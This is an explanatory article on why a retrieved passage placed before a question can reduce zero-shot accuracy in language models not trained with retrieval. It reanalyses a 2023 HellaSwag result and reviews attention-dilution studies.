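# Why retrieved passages placed before a question can ruin zero-shot accuracy in language models not trained to use them

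## How a retrieved passage reaches a language model and how its answers are scored

Retrieval-augmented generation combines a language model with a search system to answer questions. The search system finds text related to the question, and a program adds that text to the model's prompt, usually before the question. Developers use this technique because a model learns no new facts after its training ends, while the search system can retrieve newer or private documents.

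A language model never trained on questions paired with retrieved passages can score worse with a passage in the prompt than without one. In one 2023 experiment, the accuracy of such models fell to the level of random guessing.

### Tokens, logits and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole text as the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. To generate text, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding.

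The model first computes a logit for each token in the vocabulary, a raw score that can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Raising one token's logit therefore lowers the probability of every other token, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Most current language models are transformers, which use attention heads to carry information from one position in the text to another. At each position, a head computes how well that position matches itself and every earlier one. It turns the matches into attention weights, which are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and passes on a mix of information from all those positions in proportion to their weights. For instance, just before the answer to a question about Abraham Lincoln, one head might put a weight of 0.6 on the token "Lincoln",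 so that most of what it passes on comes from there. A model has many heads in each of many layers, and each head learns its own pattern of matching during training. A passage placed before the question adds more positions for every head to divide its weight among.

### Stages of training

A language model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, attributes the model's knowledge of language and facts to this stage. The result is a base model, which only continues text. In Lambert's example, a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" might well continue with more questions about capitals.

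Instruction tuning trains the model further on instructions paired with good responses, using the same next-token objective but usually counting only the response tokens. Afterwards, the same prompt yields "Paris". Task fine-tuning is narrower and trains the model further on examples of a single task, such as trivia questions with their answers. Current recipes have more steps. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family, lists midtraining and an extension to longer texts before instruction tuning, then preference tuning and reinforcement learning after it.

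A model is "not trained with retrieval" if it never saw a question paired with a retrieved passage in any of these stages. This is true of base models and many instruction-tuned models. Developers often train recent assistants on search results when teaching them to use tools, so findings about base models from 2023 don't directly apply to those assistants.

Many of the tests ahead are zero-shot, meaning the prompt contains no worked examples and the model has had no training on the task. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that a base model can have difficulty inferring the intended task from a short prompt, and that a few solved examples can clear up the ambiguity. Without examples, the only clues to what should come next are the prompt's wording and layout, and a prepended passage changes both.

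### From a collection of text to a prompt

A collection must be cut into passages before it can be searched, and passage sizes vary a lot. In *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary models with RETRO, a design pretrained with retrieval. For this comparison they cut a corpus of 330 billion tokens into 5.3 billion chunks of 64 tokens, but for their tests on open questions they used Wikipedia passages of 100 words.

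The two common ways to search for passages are matching words and comparing learned vectors. The standard formula for word matching, the older method, is BM25, which scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight and correcting for the passage's length. In the newer method, a neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and another encoder does the same for the question. *RocketQA* (2020) describes how the system then computes the dot product of the question's vector with the passages' vectors and returns the closest few passages. The system can compute the passage vectors in advance, which makes the search fast. Vector search can find a relevant passage even when its wording differs from the question's. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), Karpukhin, Oğuz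 and colleagues measured how often the top 20 passages included one with the answer, and their vector search beat a strong BM25 system by 9 to 19 percentage points.

Both methods rank passages by their resemblance to the question, and a passage can resemble the question without containing the answer. In their basic form, they also return their top results even when nothing in the collection answers the question.

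The last step is prepending, which means placing the retrieved passage in the prompt before the question. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, showed how little this requires: they left the model as it was, did no further training, and only changed its input. Here is a complete prompt without a passage, in the layout that Wang and colleagues used for open questions:

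> question: When was Abraham Lincoln born?
> answer:

And here is the same prompt with one retrieved passage, an invented text on the pattern of an example in Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*:

> title: Robert Todd Lincoln, source: Robert Todd Lincoln, a lawyer and diplomat, was the first son of Abraham Lincoln. His birth took place in Springfield, Illinois, on August 1, 1843.
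> question: When was Abraham Lincoln born?
> answer:

In both cases the model continues the text after "answer:". The correct continuation is February 12, 1809. The passage doesn't contain that date, but it contains another date of birth, in the right format, close to the name Lincoln. The model receives the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in this layout marks the passage as reference material that may be useless.

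### Scoring a choice among given endings

In a multiple-choice test the model need not write anything. The evaluator takes the prompt, attaches one candidate answer, runs the model, and reads off the probability of each token in that answer. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the arithmetic, which works with logarithms so that the product becomes a sum. For an ending made of tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on:

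log P(ending | prompt) = log P(t₁ | prompt) + log P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) + log P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) + …

A log-probability is 0 when the text is certain and becomes more negative as the text becomes less likely. The evaluator adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each candidate answer and takes the candidate with the highest total as the model's answer.

The most important test below is *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), a set of 70,000 items about everyday situations. Each item has a short description and four possible endings, one of which is real. A language model wrote the other three, and the researchers kept wrong endings that fooled automatic classifiers but not people. Humans get 95.6% right. Chance level, the accuracy of random guessing, is 25%.

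One item describes a bearded man who talks to a camera and pulls faces. In the real ending he holds up a razor and starts to shave. The table lists the four endings, shortened, with made-up log-probabilities for three prompts: the description alone, after a passage on tax law, and after a passage on cleaning a bathroom.

| Ending | No passage | Tax law passage | Bathroom passage |
|---|---|---|---|
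| Holds up a razor and shaves (correct) | −14.0 | −17.0 | −13.5 |
| Wipes another person's face | −16.0 | −19.0 | −15.5 |
| Scrubs the floor with a towel | −17.0 | −20.0 | −12.5 |
| Eats food on a ladder | −18.0 | −21.0 | −17.5 |

Without a passage, the razor ending wins by 2.0. The tax law passage lowers every total by 3, making each ending about twenty times less probable, but the razor ending still leads by 2.0, so the score doesn't change. The bathroom passage makes the correct ending slightly more probable, raising its total by 0.5, but it raises the towel ending's total by 4.5. The towel ending now leads by 1.0, so the item counts as wrong.

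A passage therefore affects this kind of score only if it changes how likely the endings are relative to one another by enough to put a different ending on top. A passage that made all four endings less likely by the same factor would leave accuracy unchanged. Qian and colleagues note that, during training, a steady rise in the probability of the right answer doesn't raise accuracy until that answer overtakes the rest, because each question contributes either 0 or 1. Likewise, a steady fall doesn't lower accuracy until another answer overtakes the right one. For accuracy to fall to 25%, the ranking of the endings must lose nearly all its connection with the right answer.

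Because log-probabilities are negative, their sum tends to favour short endings, so evaluators often divide each total by the ending's length in tokens, bytes or characters and compare the results. Some tests instead list the options with letters and compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" rather than those of the full texts. Biderman and colleagues ran several models zero-shot on the harder part of ARC, a set of mostly four-choice questions, and found that switching from plain answer texts to a lettered list lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's accuracy from 38.0% to 26.6% but raised Mixtral-8x7B's from 56.7% to 81.3%. An accuracy close to chance can thus come from the form of the prompt alone, and adding a passage can change that form.

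### Scoring a written answer

For open questions, the model generates an answer, and the evaluator checks it against one or more reference answers. The usual measure is exact match (EM), the share of generated answers identical to a reference. Wang and colleagues first lowercase both texts and remove articles, punctuation and duplicate spaces, so "february 12 1809" would match "February 12, 1809". "12 February 1809" would not match unless it were also a reference, and neither would a full sentence containing the right date.

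Because exact match is so strict, a passage can lower the score by making answers wordier as well as by making them wrong, and the score alone doesn't show which happened. Amiraz and colleagues use a looser variant that accepts any answer containing the reference, so "George Washington" counts where the reference is "Washington". Exact match also has no 25% floor, so a model that writes nonsense scores about zero. Lambert notes that exact match is standard for models with later tuning, while likelihood scoring is more common for models fresh from pretraining, which lack the question-and-answer format that exact match needs.

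### Distraction

A distractor is a passage or sentence in the prompt that does not help answer the question, such as the text about Robert Todd Lincoln. Wang and colleagues report a real case in which a model was asked who invented the first home video security system. The top search result was about Sanders Associates, a defence contractor where an engineer and several assistants developed the first home video *game console*. The model answered "sanders associates" instead of the correct answer, Marie Van Brittan Brown, even though it had been fine-tuned with retrieved passages.

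Distraction is when a model answers a question incorrectly with added text in the prompt but correctly without it. Showing this requires running the question both with and without the text. The security-system case certainly involves a distractor, but the wrong answer alone doesn't prove distraction, because the model might have missed the question without the added text too.

Experimenters also use oracle passages, chosen because they contain the correct answer. If accuracy stays low even with an oracle passage in the prompt, a poor search can't be the reason.

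The mechanics described so far do not make a loss of accuracy unavoidable. Prepending a passage changes neither the question nor what the model learned in training. The attention heads could in principle give the passage almost no weight, leaving the scores much as before. Ram and colleagues even found that prepending documents made models of various sizes considerably better at predicting running text, without any change to the models themselves. However, *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (2024) observes that models trained without retrieval often struggle to make use of additional context. It is easy to see why such a model might not benefit from a passage, but harder to see why its accuracy should fall below what it achieves with no passage at all.

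## The experiment in which one passage cut accuracy to chance

To find out whether developers should pretrain language models with retrieval, Wang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, trained two families of models on the same text. One consists of ordinary base models, which they call GPT after OpenAI's models of similar design, and the other of RETRO models, which read retrieved passages through a separate encoder. RETRO did well on standard tests with passages supplied. In a side test, the researchers put a passage straight into GPT's prompt, with no further training, to see whether it would gain too. GPT's accuracy on HellaSwag dropped to around 24.5%, where guessing gives 25%.

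The published account of this result is short: one paragraph in the main text and a brief appendix with a single row of scores.

### The items and the passages

The makers of HellaSwag took its descriptions from video captions and from how-to articles on the website WikiHow. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives one of the video items in full. A woman is outdoors with a bucket, and a dog is running about to escape its bath. The last sentence breaks off after "She", and the model has to choose how it goes on (the wording here is slightly changed):

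- washes out the bucket with soap and blow-dries the dog's head
- uses a hose to stop the dog getting soapy
- wets the dog, and it runs off again (correct)
- climbs into the bath along with the dog

The topic alone doesn't settle the matter, since every ending is about washing. Zellers and colleagues note that HellaSwag's wrong endings stay on topic.

The passages came from the models' own pretraining corpus, which was divided into 5.3 billion chunks of 64 tokens (very roughly 50 words) each. Wang and colleagues used BERT, an older language model, to turn each chunk into a vector. Comparing a query with all 5.3 billion vectors would take too long, so they sorted the vectors into about 4.2 million clusters of about 1,300 chunks each and searched only the clusters nearest to the query. They also compressed each vector to 64 bits. With these shortcuts, a search takes about 4 milliseconds per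 query when run in bulk, but it sometimes misses the closest chunk. For each HellaSwag item, they placed the top passage found for RETRO at the beginning of GPT's prompt.

Because GPT had trained on this same corpus, the passages held nothing that was new to it in principle. They were also fragments, because a cut every 64 tokens will often fall in the middle of a sentence. Wang and colleagues print neither a prompt nor a passage from this test. With an invented passage, the prompt for the dog item might look like this:

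> and let the water run until it is lukewarm. Most dogs hate the noise of a hose, so keep a firm hold on the collar, rinse off the soap and dry the head with a towel before you
> A woman is outdoors with a bucket. A dog is running about to escape its bath. She

The evaluator then scores the four endings just as it does without a passage.

### The scores

The two families have the same number of layers and the same width at each size, but RETRO has somewhat more parameters. The table gives the percentage of HellaSwag items that each model got right.

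| Parameters (GPT / RETRO) | GPT, no passage | GPT, one passage prepended | RETRO with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126M / 148M | 31.3 | 24.5 | 36.2 |
| 357M / 410M | 43.2 | 25.2 | 46.2 |
| 1.3B / 1.5B | 56.7 | 24.2 | 59.0 |
| 8.3B / 9.5B | 72.3 | 24.1 | 70.6 |

Without a passage, GPT's accuracy rises by 41 points from the smallest model to the largest. Adding a passage lowers the largest model's accuracy by 48.2 points, leaving it 0.4 points below the smallest.

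RETRO scores 2.3 to 4.9 points higher than the plain GPT model at the three smaller sizes and 1.7 points lower at the largest. So a model trained to use retrieved passages through its encoder could still choose the right ending when given passages from this collection. It is less clear that the passages helped, because the comparison includes no RETRO score without them. The small advantage could also come from the extra parameters or some other effect of the design.

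HellaSwag is also an odd choice for testing whether retrieval helps. Wang and colleagues class it as a knowledge-intensive task, but its questions are about what happens next in a scene, such as what a woman with a bucket will do, and encyclopedia entries don't contain the answers.

### Are these scores really at chance?

A model that guesses won't score exactly 25%, so the scores need a margin of error. That depends on the number of items. HellaSwag's makers keep the answers to the test set hidden, so evaluators commonly use the validation set of 10,042 items, as Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, point out. Assuming Wang and colleagues did the same, the standard error of a guesser's score is

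√(0.25 × 0.75 / 10,042) ≈ 0.0043, or 0.43 percentage points.

About 95% of guessers would therefore score between 24.15% and 25.85%. The four scores are 1.2 standard errors below 25%, 0.5 above, 1.9 below and 2.1 below. The last is just outside that range, but in a group of four independent guessers, at least one would be that far from 25% about one time in seven. Three of the four scores are below 25%, which might hint at a slight tendency to choose wrong endings, but the evidence is weak because the models answered the same questions and probably made many of the same mistakes.

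With the passage in place, the largest model's score has a 95% interval of 23.3% to 24.9%. The sample was therefore large enough to detect even a few remaining points of the model's former 47-point lead over guessing.

### The explanation that Wang and colleagues offer

They write that the passage "messes up the GPT context". They hypothesise that the retrieved text can be noisy and that GPT puts "too much attention on the noisy evidence" when it has not been pretrained on passages or suitably fine-tuned.

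This explanation makes one claim about the passages and another about the model, and the paper tests neither. It reports no attention weights, with or without a passage. It doesn't rate the passages for relevance or compare items that got a good passage with items that got a poor one. RETRO's scores fit the idea that training matters, but RETRO differs from GPT in two ways. It was trained to use passages, and it receives them through an encoder, so the passage never comes before the description in the same sequence of tokens. The comparison can't show which of these differences protected RETRO.

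The same study also shows that a prepended passage doesn't always ruin an untuned GPT's accuracy. With a Wikipedia passage before each question, the 8.3B model answered 24.43% of a set of open questions exactly right. That is far above what guessing would achieve on open questions, even though it is close to the HellaSwag scores.

The attention account has a further problem. Even if the model attends so strongly to the passage that it ignores the description of the woman and the dog, it still has to compare four endings, and some endings are more likely than others regardless of what comes before them.

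### Choosing an ending without the description

Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, measured how accurately six base models choose an ending without seeing the description. They gave each model only the four endings and took the one with the highest average log-probability per token as its answer. Four of the six models are close in size to Wang and colleagues' GPT models, whose scores with a passage are in the last column.

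| Parameters (Hoffmann / Wang) | Endings only | Description and endings | GPT with passage, description and endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117M / 126M | 29.2 | 33.5 | 24.5 |
| 417M / 357M | 35.6 | 44.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.4B / 1.3B | 43.2 | 56.7 | 24.2 |
| 7.1B / 8.3B | 50.4 | 69.5 | 24.1 |

The two sets of models had different training data, so the comparison is approximate, but their ordinary scores are within three points of each other at every size, and the 1.3B and 1.4B models score the same. The 8.3B GPT model would therefore probably also get about half the items right from the endings alone. Given a passage and the description as well, it got fewer than half that many right. Of the six models that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, only the smallest, at 44 million parameters, came near chance on endings alone, with 25.8%. The largest, at 280 billion, reached 57.0%.

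A different type of model scored similarly. In *Pre-training Is (Almost) All You Need*, Tamborrino, Pellicanò and colleagues (2020) used RoBERTa-large, which learned to fill in missing words instead of continuing text. It got 50.8% of HellaSwag right from the endings alone, with no training on the task. They attribute this to pretraining on human writing, which leads the model to score human-written endings higher, and in HellaSwag only the right ending is written by a human.

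The wrong endings do have visible flaws. Chizhov and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash check the whole validation set, and compared a sample of its verdicts with those of human annotators. Gemini flagged bad grammar or typos in the wrong endings of 68.6% of items, but in the right endings of only 24.1%. A model needs no description to mark down a wrong ending such as the one that advises the reader to improve a car seat by using "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl".

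In another test, closer to the prepending experiment, Chizhov and colleagues replaced the description with three sentences of "Lorem ipsum", the dummy Latin that page designers use. The model then had only irrelevant text before the endings. Across ten models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy ranged from about 32% to 67%. Pythia 1B, an open model close in size to the 1.3B GPT, got about 36%, down from about 45% with the real description.

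In one case, dummy text lowered accuracy more than an empty prompt did. Gemma 3 12B scored 79.2% with the description, 64.6% with an empty prompt and 52.3% with "Lorem ipsum". Irrelevant text can therefore worsen a model's ranking of the endings. But 52.3% is still about twice chance, even though this test removed the description entirely. Wang and colleagues kept the description directly before the ending and put the passage before the description.

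### What could bring accuracy down to 25%

It helps to split an ending's score into two parts:

log P(ending | passage, description) = log P(ending) + shift

The first part is how probable the ending is by itself, and the shift is what the text before it adds or subtracts. If that text shifts all four endings equally, as with the tax law passage earlier, accuracy stays at what the model gets from the endings alone, which is 29% to 50% at these sizes. Normally the description raises the right ending relative to the others, which lifts accuracy above that. For accuracy to fall to 25%, the passage has to cancel the description's help and also change how the endings would rank by themselves.

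The passages must have made the 8.3B model guess on nearly all items, unless they also steered it towards wrong endings. If they had made it guess on nine items out of ten and had not affected the tenth, accuracy would have been 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 72.3%, or 29.7%, far above the 24.1% observed.

The four scores are so close to 25% that they look more like a complete loss of information about which ending is right than the effect of passages that favour wrong endings. The invented passage in the dog example does favour wrong endings, because it mentions a hose, soap and drying the head, words that appear in the first two endings and not in the correct one. If the search often returned such passages, accuracy could fall, but there is no obvious reason for it to stop at 25%. A passage that always pointed to a wrong ending would take the score to zero. To land near 25% at each size, the passages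 would have had to spoil 22% of the smallest model's right answers, then 42%, 57% and 67% as the models grew, while correcting none of the wrong ones, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

A base model may treat the passage as the main document and the woman and the dog as an interruption, and so rate each ending by how well it continues the passage. The endings that gain would then differ from item to item, with little relation to the right answer, so accuracy would drift towards 25% but not below it. This is probably the best version of what Wang and colleagues had in mind, but it requires a very strong effect. The passage would have to outweigh both the endings' own plausibility and the description, which is closer to them, on almost every item and in models of very different ability. A passage unrelated to the endings should shift all their scores by similar amounts and leave their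 order largely unchanged, much as "Lorem ipsum" did for most models.

A fault in the test could also explain the drop to chance, since adding text to a prompt can cause errors in the scoring program, for instance if it counts tokens to find where the ending starts. Some faults can be ruled out. The prompts weren't too long. WikiHow endings average 41 tokens and video endings 13, the passage has 64, and the researchers fine-tuned the same models on sequences of 2,048. A fault that merely hid the description would have produced the accuracy models get from the endings alone. If all four endings had received equal scores, the program would presumably have picked the same position every time. Chizhov and colleagues count between 2,468 and 2,552 right answers in each of the four positions, so accuracy would have been between 24.6% and 25.4%, but the two largest models scored below that range.

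The evaluation may have matched scores to the wrong endings or scored the wrong stretch of text. Either fault would give about 25% at every model size, with small random differences, as in the table. Nobody has shown that such a fault occurred, and Wang and colleagues' ordinary GPT scores agree well with those of Hoffmann and colleagues, so their scoring worked when there was no passage. But a fault would explain the numbers more easily than either of the other accounts, and readers can't rule it out without a printed prompt or the scores of individual endings.

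### Controls that would separate these causes

Wang and colleagues compared one passage with no passage. A few more runs would have narrowed things down a good deal:

- *A random passage* from the same 5.3 billion chunks. If it also brought accuracy to 25%, the content of the passage would hardly matter, and neither would the quality of the search.
- *Neutral text of the same length.* The results with "Lorem ipsum" suggest that accuracy would stay well above chance. If it didn't, a fault would become the leading suspect.
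- *The passage after the description*, directly before the ending. This should hurt more than the original order if the model is continuing the passage, since the passage is now the nearest text. At 25% there is little room to get worse, so the test would be most useful with a passage that does only moderate damage in front.
- *A separator or labels.* For open questions, the same researchers marked the parts of the prompt with words such as "source:" and "question:". They describe no such markers for HellaSwag. If a line saying where the passage ends restored much of the accuracy, the layout would be to blame.
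- *Other tasks.* They ran GPT and RETRO on nine tasks but report the effect of prepending on HellaSwag only. Lambada, where the model must predict the last word of a text, would have been especially useful. GPT's largest model gets 73.9% there without a passage, and guessing among all possible words gets almost nothing, so one could see whether the model still predicted text sensibly.

Wang and colleagues warn that zero-shot scores vary with the format of the prompt. The warning is about their comparison of GPT and RETRO, where the gaps are a few points, but it applies at least as much to a test that changed only the prompt.

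### The search for a replication

No one seems to have published a repeat of the test. Two later studies compare GPT with RETRO but test other things. *InstructRetro* (2023), by some of the same researchers, looks at question answering before and after instruction tuning. *GPT vs RETRO* (2024) compares the two designs on six datasets chosen for retrieval and finds RETRO better in zero-shot use. Like the original 2023 study, it attributes GPT's weakness to pretraining that never taught the model to extract information from retrieved text, and it also doesn't measure attention.

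The closest thing to a replication is a more recent study, *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026). Singh, Yu and colleagues trained their own base models, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, and tested them with and without retrieval on nine benchmarks, including HellaSwag. These models had no training with retrieval either. For the retrieval tests, the researchers prepended five passages of up to 900 tokens each, which can fill the models' entire 4,096-token window and is up to 70 times as much added text as in the NVIDIA test.

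They report no collapse, and their analysis makes an unreported one unlikely. They fitted a formula that predicts the error rate from the size of the model, the amount of pretraining and the size of the searchable collection. For HellaSwag, its predictions were off by about 4% of the error rate on average, and in the fitted formula retrieval raised accuracy, more so in larger models. If the passages had reduced every model to guessing, the error rate with retrieval would have been 75% for all of them, and a formula in which retrieval raises accuracy could not have predicted the error rates so closely.

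The gain was unimpressive, however. When Singh and colleagues measured the probability of the right ending instead of accuracy, retrieval helped only slightly or did harm on tasks such as HellaSwag. Prepending passages made very little difference on Lambada.

The 2026 experiment used newer models than the 2023 one, a search encoder much stronger than BERT, and passages long enough to contain whole paragraphs instead of fragments. Any of these differences might have prevented a drop in accuracy, so the 2026 result does not prove the 2023 scores wrong. It does show that models of up to 3 billion parameters, not trained to use retrieved passages, can still choose HellaSwag endings far better than chance when a great deal of retrieved text precedes the item.

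## How added text takes attention away from the question

Wang and colleagues said that accuracy on HellaSwag fell to chance because the model paid too much attention to a noisy passage, but they did not measure attention. Other researchers have since measured it in other tests. Added text must take some attention weight away from the question because of how the weights are calculated, and the measurements suggest that the amount depends more on the text's content than on its length.

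### The formula and a worked example

An attention head scores how well each token matches the current position, and the softmax function turns these scores into attention weights:

weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s_T))

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, T is the number of tokens, and e is about 2.718.

Prepending a passage adds one term to the denominator for each of the passage's tokens. Every term is greater than zero, however low the score, so the weight of every other token falls, an effect called attention dilution. The question's scores may also change, because its tokens now come after the passage and take in information from it, but the example below keeps those scores fixed.

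As an illustration, suppose the question has 60 tokens, each with an attention score of 2, and the passage has 64 tokens. Real scores vary across tokens and heads. The question's terms add up to 60 × e², or about 443.

| Score of each passage token | Sum of the passage's terms | Question's share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 473 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 1,285 | 0.26 |

The passage has the same length in every row. Each extra point of score multiplies a token's term by 2.7, so small differences in score have a large effect. Cutting the question's share to half takes 443 passage tokens, or about seven passages, if each token scores 0, but only 22 tokens if each scores 3.

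The example leaves out a common feature of real heads, which tend to put a lot of weight on the first token of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe this "attention sink" in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* and argue that it prevents heads from mixing too much information. The sink also reduces dilution. Suppose the first token has a score of 6.1, which gives it the same weight as the whole question, so that each starts with 0.50. A passage whose tokens score 3 then lowers the question's share to 0.20. The question keeps 41% of its original weight, compared with 26% without a sink.

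When nothing in the text is relevant, some heads do seem to put more of their attention on the first token, where it does little harm. *AttnComp* (2025) reports a test of 16 heads in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These heads gave about the same weight to the first token whether the prompt held the 20 best search results or much lower-ranked ones, but the weight rose substantially with 20 random Wikipedia documents.

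But the question can lose attention as well. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) measured this in GPT-2 XL, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, by placing a short irrelevant text before a query. In one group of attention heads, the added text received 0.25 of the attention. The first token lost 0.11, and the words expressing the relation in the query (such as "capital of") lost 0.09. The researchers selected these heads for their part in the interference, so an average head probably shifts less.

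### Why a longer prompt needs a bigger lead

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, call the same effect score dilution and prove a limit on how much weight a useful token can keep. Suppose that one token holds the information the model needs, and that at least m other tokens have scores no more than Δ below it. The useful token's weight is then at most

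1 / (1 + m × e^(−Δ))

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the useful token's own term makes the numerator 1. In the denominator, that token contributes 1 and each of the m other tokens scoring within Δ points of it contributes at least e^(−Δ). The useful token's share of attention is therefore at most 1/(1 + me^(−Δ)). With Δ = 2, that limit is about 0.10 for 64 such tokens and about 0.01 for 640.

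They also work out how large a lead in score the useful token needs. If the other T − 1 tokens all score Δ below it, it gets half of the attention when e^Δ = T − 1, or Δ = ln(T − 1). The required lead is 4.1 points for 60 tokens, 10.4 for 32,768 and 13.8 for a million. It grows with the length of the prompt because a fixed lead gives the useful token a fixed multiple of each competitor's weight, while the number of competitors keeps rising. Doubling the prompt's length adds about 0.7 points. A 64-token passage roughly doubles the length of a 60-token question, so its length alone raises the required lead by about that much.

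This is the worst case, in which every other token is an equally close competitor. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, assume instead that the competitors' scores vary at random. The highest of these scores tends to rise with the number of competitors, so the useful token's lead must grow at least as fast as the square root of the logarithm of that number. This is slower growth than in the worst case, partly because the calculation ignores the combined effect of many weak competitors. Ghaffari and colleagues stress that the number should count only tokens with a realistic chance of scoring close to the useful one, rather than every token in the prompt, and a long prompt may contain few such tokens.

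Experiments that only lengthen a prompt can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of competitors. Bansal and colleagues asked Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to find a single planted bug in a program, or a single error in a log of bank transactions. Accuracy dropped sharply as they added more code or more transactions. However, every added line of code was another place where the bug might have been, so both quantities grew together.

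### Why the first hard distractors do the most damage

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, kept the length fixed and changed the content. They built prompts of up to 128,000 tokens from one passage that contained the answer and many that didn't. Some of these were hard distractors, which BM25 had retrieved for the question. The rest were either random Wikipedia passages or a repeated filler text about green grass and a blue sky.

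As the share of hard distractors rose from zero to 100%, accuracy fell steeply at first and then levelled off. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one set of questions, 58% of the total drop in accuracy came from the first 10% of hard distractors. If each distractor had reduced accuracy equally, that figure would have been 10%.

The softmax formula predicts this shape. Gao and colleagues selected the heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that matched the question most strongly with the answer passage, about 1 to 2% of all heads. In these heads, the answer passage scored 7 to 10 points higher than the filler but only 2 to 3 points higher than the hard distractors. The average gap between the two kinds of distractor was 5.8 points, so one token from a hard distractor adds about as much to the softmax denominator as 340 filler tokens.

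If the distractors make up most of the denominator, replacing just 1% of the filler with hard distractors cuts the answer passage's weight by about three quarters. Replacing 10% cuts it by 97%, so adding more hard distractors can reduce it only slightly further. The difference of 5.8 points is about eight times the 0.7 points lost by doubling the prompt.

One result from Gao and colleagues fits this explanation less well. They started with a prompt of about 131,000 tokens in which 20% of the distractor text was hard and 80% was random, and removed only random passages until 47,000 tokens were left. In a second series, they started with the opposite mixture and removed only hard distractors. Accuracy improved about equally in both. If the random passages had competed for attention as weakly as the repeated filler, removing them would have barely changed the answer passage's weight. Random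 passages may compete more strongly than the filler, which was the only weak distractor in the reported measurements, or length itself may do harm in prompts this long. Gao and colleagues conclude that filtering helps mostly by shortening the prompt, unless it removes nearly all the hard distractors.

Competition also matters in much shorter prompts. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 snippets of 50 words each, one of which contained the answer. With that snippet alone, the small model Phi-2 got 52.5% of answers exactly right. Adding 19 hard distractors lowered this to 24.5%. Replacing 15 of the 19 with low-ranked passages of the same length raised it to 30.5%, recovering 6 of the 28 lost points. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct recovered 4.5 of 29.5 points, which could be chance. Given the formula, we would expect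 only a small recovery, because four hard distractors stayed in the prompt. But the experiment can't show whether those four or the length of the prompt caused the remaining loss.

A passage can compete for a model's attention even when it is about something else. Ghaffari and colleagues asked models to find one record among 300, in prompts of about 20,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 was always right when the other records were unrelated text, or came from the same domain but gave different attributes. When they followed the same template as the right record but described other people or things, it was right 88.9% of the time. GPT-4.1 fell only to 96.7%, a drop that could be due to chance. Oddly, records with names very similar to the right one did less damage, perhaps because the models could still tell them apart by first name.

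### A million tokens

The strongest evidence for dilution comes from prompts far longer than a question with a retrieved passage. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on 256 documents at a time, to output the code number of the document that answered a query. They then tested it with a whole collection of documents in the prompt. On one dataset, it was right for 95.8% of queries with 500 documents in the prompt, but for 0.2% with 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens.

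They then split an attention layer's output into what came from the right document and what came from everything else. In layer 19, where the first digit of the answer emerges, the part from the right document was 0.91 times the size of the whole output when there were 500 documents. With 10,000 documents, that ratio fell to 0.01, while the whole output shrank by only about a third. The heads were still passing on plenty of information, but nearly all of it came from the wrong documents.

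Gollapudi and colleagues made two changes that together raised accuracy at a million tokens from 0.2% to 20.0%. They multiplied all the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents, which widens the right document's lead as the prompt gets longer. They also dropped all but the 256 most promising documents partway through the model. They conclude that attention dilution is the main bottleneck at this scale. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, because they changed how the heads distribute attention and accuracy rose.

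Dilution doesn't explain the whole drop in accuracy. An ordinary vector search trained on the same data fell from 95.5% to 20.2% as the collection grew, even though it scores each document separately and has no attention to dilute. Larger collections contain more documents that look like the right one. Dilution does seem to explain why the unmodified language model did so much worse than the vector search at a million tokens. Google's Gemini-3-flash, with no training for the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2%, about the same as the vector search.

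### Length against competition

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested the two explanations against each other while recording attention. Each prompt contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends by asking for the river's code. Liu surrounded this sentence with either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or competing statements in the same form, such as a secret code for another noun. The length of the prompt and the position of the right sentence were the same in both cases. The five models came from four families and had 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and one of them, Llama-3.2-3B, was a base model.

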